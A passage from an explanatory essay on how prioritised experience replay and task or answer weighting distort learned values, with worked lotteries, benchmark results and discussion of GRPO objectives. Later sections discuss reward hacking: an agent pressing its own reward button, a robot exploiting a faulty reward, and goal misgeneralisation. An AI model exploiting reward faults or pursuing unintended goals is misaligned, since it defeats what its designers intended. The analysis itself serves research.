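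The priorities therefore favour outcomes that pull the estimate back towards its earlier value. If the estimates stop changing and the two networks give the same values, all priorities equal the small constant and replay becomes uniform. With squared error and a look-up table, the correct mean is then a fixed point. But continual updates can keep the two networks' estimates different, and the resulting distortions may not cancel, because a prize moves the estimate much further than a blank and stored priorities can be out of date.

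Sujit and colleagues tested ReLo on a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 2 at the goal and a state near the centre whose reward varied randomly between −0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary prioritised replay kept replaying transitions with the random reward and often failed to learn the route to the goal with limited experience. Uniform replay and ReLo did better. The random reward was symmetric, so this experiment measured wasted updates and not the bias from skewed outcomes.

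ReLo also outperformed ordinary prioritised replay in aggregate scores on simulated robots, MinAtar and 24 Atari games, though the Atari training was short, at two million frames. It beat both uniform and ordinary prioritised replay on six of the nine robot-control tasks. On MinAtar, ordinary prioritised replay scored below uniform replay on Seaquest and Space Invaders, while ReLo was comparable to or better than uniform replay across the suite.

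After training, the researchers measured the TD errors on new experience. For a simulated four-legged robot learning to run, the average error was 0.62 with uniform replay, 2.24 with prioritised replay and 0.35 with ReLo. But for a simulated cheetah, ReLo had the largest error, 0.12, against 0.02 and 0.03 for the other two methods. Small TD errors also don't prove that the values are accurate.

### Priorities for pairs and priorities for outcomes

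A priority that depends only on the state and action cannot change the mix of outcomes for that pair. Each recorded outcome has the same chance of selection, so the average target among the draws equals the average in the buffer, however often the agent replays the pair.

If the priority depends on the outcome, the average can shift. Let g be the total influence of a transition, counting both its sampling probability and its importance weight. Under squared error, the weighted average of the targets y for one pair is

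mean(y) + covariance(g, y) / mean(g).

The second term is the bias at the current estimate. In the lottery, with α = 1, no weights and an estimate of 1, it equals 49, which moves the average target from 1 to 50. The term is zero if influence is unrelated to the target, for example when outcomes are symmetric and the estimate is correct. Full importance weights also remove it, whatever the priority rule. Changing the loss can instead compensate for the bias by shrinking each update from a frequently drawn outcome.

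The next table applies this rule to the lottery with a 1% chance of 100, whose true value is 1. Where relevant, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. All methods except LAP, PAL and UPER use squared error.

| Method | Does the sampled outcome affect priority or weight? | Lottery's calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prioritised replay | Yes | 3.30 |
| LAP | Yes, but the loss partly compensates | 0.16 |
| PAL | No priority, but the loss reduces the influence of large errors | 0.16 |
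| UPER | Yes, through the distance to the target | About 4.4 |
| ReaPER | Yes | 3.30 |
| ReLo | Yes, while the two networks differ | 1, if the estimates settle |
| DisCor | Not here, because the targets contain no estimates | 1 |
| Exact expected-error priorities | No | 1 |

The calculation for ReLo covers only the limit in which the networks agree, and the calculation for UPER assumes exact quantiles. A value of 1 in the table does not show how quickly an agent would learn it.

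Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's corrected sampler applies the rule directly by drawing uniformly from a pair's recorded outcomes. Other recent work keeps the original approach. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on training language and vision-language models, presents standard prioritised replay with TD-error priorities and importance weights whose correction rises to full strength.

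Training some pairs more than others causes bias even when the mix of outcomes is preserved. In the two-room example, prioritising by the exact Bellman error would raise the shared estimate from 1 to 1.66 at the common setting.

### How outcomes can re-enter through estimation error

An agent has to estimate a pair's priority from sampled outcomes, and doing so can bring the distortion back. Panahi and colleagues base their expected-error priorities on a learned estimate, h, of the average TD error. Suppose h is 0 for the lottery and moves by 1% of each new error. A prize with an error of 99 raises h to 0.99, while a blank with an error of −1 lowers it to −0.01. If the agent updates h before recording a transition's priority, the prize gets a priority of 0.99 and the blank 0.01.

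Computing the priority before updating h would avoid this immediate link. Storing one priority for each pair would be safer, because all outcomes recorded for that pair would then change priority together. The same applies to priorities based on ensemble disagreement. A single prize may make the predictors disagree more about the lottery, but the mix of outcomes stays the same as long as prizes and blanks share the new priority.

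Sharing priorities is harder when states rarely repeat, as in games played from screen images. The buffer may then contain only one outcome for each exact state and action. A flexible network trained to predict the average error could memorise which screens came before a prize, so its prediction would approach the TD error it was meant to replace. A less flexible network would memorise less because it would have to average over similar screens, but this averaging can also hide real differences between states.

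## Whether a different value estimate is a different objective

An agent that plays the lottery when a larger sure reward is available has misjudged the lottery's value. It also behaves as if it were pursuing something other than the highest average reward. Whether prioritised replay has changed the agent's objective depends on what "objective" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

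### Four meanings of "objective"

The specified reward is the signal that the designers implemented, and an agent optimises it by earning as much of it as possible on average. Prioritised replay does not change this signal, because it changes neither the stored rewards nor the rewards the environment gives.

The loss is the quantity that each update of the value estimates reduces, and prioritised replay changes the effective loss. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that prioritised sampling with squared error acts like uniform sampling with the error raised to the power 2 + α(1 − β). A different loss need not lead to different values, since these losses all have the same minimum when each estimate can match a single target.

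The revealed criterion is the rule that describes the agent's choices. If an agent chooses the lottery over a sure 3 but chooses a sure 3.5 over the lottery, it ranks the lottery between the two, whatever its designers specified. Prioritised replay can change this criterion, but the change appears in the agent's choices only where the value estimates are distorted enough to reorder the options.

The attributed goal is the goal an observer thinks the trained agent is pursuing, usually inferred to predict its behaviour in new situations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a motivation as a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to some outcome. Attributing a motivation in this sense models the AI's behaviour without claiming that a matching mechanism exists inside it.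 A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that AIs that behave almost identically in training can act very differently in deployment if their motivations differ.

Prioritised replay could change the goal attributed to an agent by changing which experiences influence the network most. A biased value estimate alone does not show that this has happened. In a look-up table, for example, the estimate applies to one state-action pair and does not indicate how the agent would act elsewhere.

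### Does the bias affect only the speed of learning?

There is a good case for treating prioritised replay as only a way to learn faster. In a deterministic environment whose values the model can represent exactly, prioritising doesn't move the fixed point. Where prioritising does move it, the schedule of Schaul and colleagues ends with full correction. On this view, a bias in the middle of training doesn't change the objective, just as a network's random initial values don't.

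The argument doesn't apply to agents such as Ape-X, which never fully correct for prioritised sampling, and it is weaker for agents that divide importance weights by the largest weight in each batch. Even full correction cannot change which experience the agent collected while acting on its earlier value estimates.

For an agent with full correction and a fixed divisor, poor data seems to be a problem of exploration, which uniform replay shares and which more tries of the neglected action would solve. If the agent instead holds β at 0.4, more tries only bring the estimate closer to the distorted value.

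### A different summary of the same rewards

The average is one way to summarise an action's possible rewards in a single number. Prioritised replay with squared error uses a different summary, the number that minimises its effective loss. The agent applies this summary to every one-step gamble, so it ranks them all on one scale and never prefers A to B, B to C and also C to A.

This ranking differs from risk aversion or risk seeking as economists usually model them. In expected utility theory, an agent gives each reward a utility and maximises the average utility. The following calculation, which uses squared error and the common setting of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, shows that no choice of utilities would reproduce the ranking.

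| Option | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 90% chance of 100 | 90 | 83.4 |
| 10% chance of 86 | 8.6 | 14.3 |
| 9% chance of 100 | 9 | 15.4 |

The agent prefers a sure 86 to a 90% chance of 100, but it prefers a 9% chance of 100 to a 10% chance of 86. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by ten. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, this also divides both expected utilities by ten and leaves their order unchanged. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore choose 86 both times or 100 both times. People show the same reversal, which economists call the common ratio effect.

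The strongest reply is that this criterion is too unstable to count as an objective. It changes with α, β, the loss function and the number of random draws the environment uses to resolve the same lottery. If it did count, ordinary DQN agents would also have a different objective, because uniform replay with the Huber loss values a 1% chance of 100 at about 0.01. That seems acceptable, since such an agent does choose by something closer to the median than the mean, but it means prioritised replay isn't the only method that would count as changing the objective.

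Shifts in value estimates differ in what would remove them. More data corrects an estimate that rests on an unlucky sample, and a better network can distinguish two rooms that had shared a compromise value. Both shifts are naturally described as errors in estimating expected reward. Neither more data nor a better network corrects the lottery's value while α(1 − β) stays above zero. The agent is then using a different criterion, which is a weaker claim than saying that it has a different goal.

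### When task selection distorts beliefs about chance

Some training methods, such as Robust Prioritized Level Replay, prioritise whole tasks instead of single transitions. Robust Prioritized Level Replay keeps a buffer of levels (configurations of an environment, such as mazes with different walls). The agent practises most on the levels with the highest estimated learning potential, which the method typically calculates from TD errors.

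Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that this selection can change which policy is best, even though the rewards within each level stay the same. They describe the resulting policy as optimised for a different utility function from the true one. This happens only when the agent cannot tell from its observations which version of a level it faces. If it can tell, it can learn the right action for each version regardless of how often each appears.

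In the first experiment, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct in the rest and gives a reward of 10. The agent cannot see which is correct. Always choosing the banana gives an average reward of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and always choosing the apple gives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Prioritised selection kept changing the share of levels where the apple was correct, so the better choice kept switching during training. Agents trained this way did worse than agents trained on random levels.

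Jiang and colleagues then held the share of apple levels at 70% and let the method select only the room layout. Agents trained this way solved more complex layouts. The remedy resembles Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's corrected sampler, which also keeps the mix of outcomes unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues' second experiment used a driving game with invisible black ice, which is rare in most levels. They expected that a method that selects difficult levels could make agents too cautious by training them as if ice were common. The table gives average scores over ten runs on Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not seen in training.

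| Training method | Usual amount of ice | Ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 581 | 95 |
| Prioritised levels | 543 | 43 |
| Prioritised levels with ice at its natural rate | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

Prioritised selection gave the worst average in both conditions. It did so by exposing agents to less ice than random selection did, which was unexpected. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because scores are higher on tracks without ice, so agents can fall further short of the best possible score there. SAMPLR, their proposed correction, can still select icy levels, but it replaces the rewards and next states used in training with simulated ones, drawn according to the true chance of ice given what the agent has observed.

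These agents used PPO, which adjusts a policy directly with help from a value network and has no buffer of old transitions. The experiments therefore support the general argument about sampling and chance but do not measure how prioritised transition replay affects Q-learning. The driving result also shows that an event's danger is not a reliable guide to the direction of a distortion, because the direction depends on what the priority measures.

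### Reweighting without a value function

When language models are trained on problems with checkable answers, researchers can often write down the objective that a weighting scheme implies. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. GRPO has no value network, so it involves no TD errors or bootstrapping.

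Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several such methods maximise the average of some function of p, the probability that the model solves a problem. For REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the function is p itself. For GRPO it is close to the arcsine of the square root of p, and for training only on correct answers it is close to the logarithm of p.

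These functions can rank models differently. Suppose one model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while another solves the first 25% of the time and the second 1% of the time. The second model scores higher under REINFORCE because its average success rate is 13%, against 10% for the first. The first model scores higher under GRPO's function and the logarithm, which penalise the near-total failure on one problem more heavily.

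Davis and Recht also give the best argument against overstating this. If the model is expressive enough to solve every problem with certainty, that solution maximises all of these functions, and the choice between them affects only the path of training. The same holds for value learning when a network can fit every state-action pair. In both cases, the weighting determines where the model performs worse when it cannot do everything well.

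*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as a change in the distribution of problems. Weighting some problems more heavily is equivalent to training on a set in which they are more common, and this set changes as the model improves. Under GRPO's idealised weighting, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as one it solves half the time. The paper concludes that no weighting is best in general, because the best one depends on which measure of success the designer wants to raise.

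Other work from 2026 applies prioritised replay itself to this kind of training. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) gives each problem a priority of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so problems the model solves half the time get the highest priority. In a small test with 1,000 maths problems and 250 training steps, prioritised training scored above uniform sampling at almost every point. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) also reuses problems with a success rate near 50%, and reports faster early gains in accuracy.

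Both methods reuse only the problem and have the current model write new answers. The mix of right and wrong answers therefore follows the current model's probabilities, and the methods change only each problem's share of training.

In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) replay the answers themselves, using the size of each answer's advantage as its priority. Suppose one of eight answers to a problem is correct. Its advantage is seven times the size of each wrong answer's, so with their priority exponent of 0.5 it is about 2.6 times as likely to be replayed. As with the lottery's prizes and blanks, two outcomes of the same situation get different priorities.

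Yoo and colleagues leave out importance weights because their method is meant to train more on unusual answers. They acknowledge that the resulting updates do not recover the original objective. To stay closer to it, they keep all the newly written answers in every batch and discard stored ones after ten training steps. Their largest model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.8% to 29.4%, though this gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Two smaller models each gained about 0.6 percentage points.

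A related problem can arise without replay. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (2026) analyses training in which the model that generates the answers differs slightly from the copy that learns from them. This mismatch distorts the weights on individual tokens (the units of text a model produces), which has the same effect as adding an unintended term to the objective.

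### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects the premise of the arguments so far, that the agent is trying to obtain reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the agent need not come to care about reward itself. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the AI was using when it earned the reward, which were about rubbish and bins. The AI may later work out that the button produces the reward and still have no motive to seize the button.

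If this is right, replaying an event more often could affect what an agent comes to pursue, because each replay strengthens the same computations. Turner considers an AI that presses its own reward button by chance early in training and so becomes more likely to press it again. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it. Prioritised replay would probably make such an accident more serious, since an unexpected reward has a large TD error and the agent would train on that one press many times.

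The argument applies less directly to the agents that normally use prioritised replay. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without planning ahead. A Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest predicted return, so it explicitly uses a prediction of reward in every decision.

Turner discusses value iteration, a relative of Q-learning in which a large, distant reward spreads back through a table of estimates until the agent sets out to collect it. Turner argues that the theorems guaranteeing this result don't apply to real agents, because they won't try every action. Incomplete exploration limits which rewards a Q-learning agent discovers, but it gives no reason to think the agent will ignore a reward it has already found and stored. Yoo and colleagues' replay method is closer to Turner's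 setting, because each replay directly changes the probability of an answer.

Critics of the essay argue that training will often favour agents that do seek reward. An agent that understands its situation and does whatever it expects will be rewarded will score higher than one that simply does the task, wherever the two differ. Seth Herd, answering the question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that advanced agents which plan with a model of the world are likely to maximise reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Some of the disagreement is verbal, because "optimization target" can mean either what the learning algorithm favours or what the resulting policy pursues.

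The lottery experiments cannot settle this dispute, because the lottery would be played both by an agent that seeks reward but overestimates rare prizes and by one that had come to pursue the prize for its own sake. A test would need to separate the prize from its reward, as Turner's definition of a reward optimiser does, by letting the agent choose between doing the task without getting the reward and getting the reward without doing the task.

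### A rare reward bug

Suppose designers want a simulated robot to deliver boxes and set a reward of 3 for each delivery, but a fault in the reward code gives it 100 whenever it drops a box in one corner. Any prediction of what prioritised replay would do here is an inference from the sampling rule and the fixed-point formula.

The first accidental drop has a TD error of nearly 100. If the buffer holds 100,000 transitions and the other errors are about 1, an agent that samples 32 transitions uniformly per update replays the drop once every 3,125 updates on average. With prioritised sampling at α = 0.6, it replays the drop about once every 200 updates. Importance weights with β = 0.4 shrink each of these updates, but the drop still has about five times as much total influence as under uniform replay, so the agent learns to exploit the fault sooner.

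If the fault produces a reward every time, both kinds of replay lead to the correct value of 100. The robot that drops boxes in the corner is then maximising the specified reward, and the failure is that this reward differs from what the designers intended. Prioritised replay didn't cause that difference. It only brought the consequences forward, by bringing the agent's estimates into line with the specified reward sooner.

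The two gaps interact differently if the fault gives a reward of 100 on 1% of drops and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1 per drop. The table shows which option a robot would choose after training on both, depending on the guaranteed reward for the intended task. Prioritised replay uses α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and the Huber loss has a threshold of 1.

| Reward for the task | Option with the higher average reward | Uniform replay, squared error | Prioritised replay, squared error | Uniform replay, Huber loss |
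|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Task | Task | Task | Task |
| 3 | Task | Task | Fault | Task |
| 0.5 | Fault | Fault | Fault | Task |

When the task reward is 3, prioritised replay makes the robot exploit the fault, which reduces the specified reward it collects and worsens the intended outcome. When the task reward is 0.5, the robot with accurate values exploits the fault. The robot trained with the Huber loss sticks to the intended task only because the loss makes it badly underestimate the fault's average reward. Better value estimates can therefore lead to a worse outcome when the reward is wrong.

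Language-model training could amplify a faulty reward in a similar way. If the checking program mistakenly accepts one wrong answer in a group where all the others fail, that answer gets a large advantage, and the method of Yoo and colleagues would replay it more often. Their age limit on stored answers would restrict how long any one mistake could be reused.

### A rare catastrophe

A rare disaster also produces a large TD error. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 2 on 99% of trips and ends in a crash with a reward of −98 on the rest. Its true value is 1, but an agent using prioritised replay with squared error and the common setting learns a value of −1.30, so it takes a safe route worth 0 instead.

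The agent earns less of the specified reward because of this caution, but the caution may suit the designers if they set the crash penalty too low. If they had counted a crash as −300, the shortcut's value would be about −1, and the safe route would be correct. The bias would then have compensated for a mistake in the reward, although nothing in the method matches the size of the bias to the size of the mistake.

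The bias reduces caution when disaster is the usual result, as it does for Lin's risky action. The Huber loss also weakens the caution. At the common setting, the shortcut's value would settle at about 1.88, slightly below the 1.99 under uniform replay but well above its true value of 1.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's slippery-grid experiment is the closest to this case, though it didn't establish that overestimating the danger of holes caused the prioritised agents' poorer results. In Jiang and colleagues' icy-road experiment, prioritised task selection had the opposite effect, reducing the agents' exposure to the hazard.

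### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal when the reward is correct and its value estimates are accurate for almost everything it meets in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much as looking for the cheese. If the greatest possible return is 1 and the two goals conflict in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore produce such a mouse.

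The proposed remedy is to select mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the agent's actual return. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it has to practise in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralise in this way within the set of mazes available for training.

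In the experiments, agents trained on randomly selected mazes went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. With regret-based selection, 1% was enough, and the most advanced version needed even less. Regret-based selection made these rare mazes a larger share of training, which changed what the mouse pursued without changing the reward.

The remedy failed in a harder task where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. The selection method estimated the best possible return in a maze from the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the mazes where the two goals conflicted, chests were scarce and the agent seldom got a high return by chance, so the method underestimated the agent's regret. One regret-based method did worse than random selection, but it did well when the researchers supplied the exact best return.

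These methods estimated regret from returns, not from TD errors, and they changed which mazes the agent entered. Prioritised replay can only repeat transitions already in the buffer. It might still have a similar effect, because the TD error is large both when a mouse expects a reward in the corner and finds none, and when it unexpectedly finds the cheese elsewhere. Importance weights with β = 1 would return these rare events to their original share of the average update, which would probably remove most of the benefit.

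Extra training on rare situations helps only if the reward is right in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those situations. In the robot example, an agent that keeps delivering boxes where the fault would give a reward of 100 has high regret, so selecting situations by regret would train the agent on them until it learned to exploit the fault. The paper suggests that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare situations instead of assuming the reward is right.
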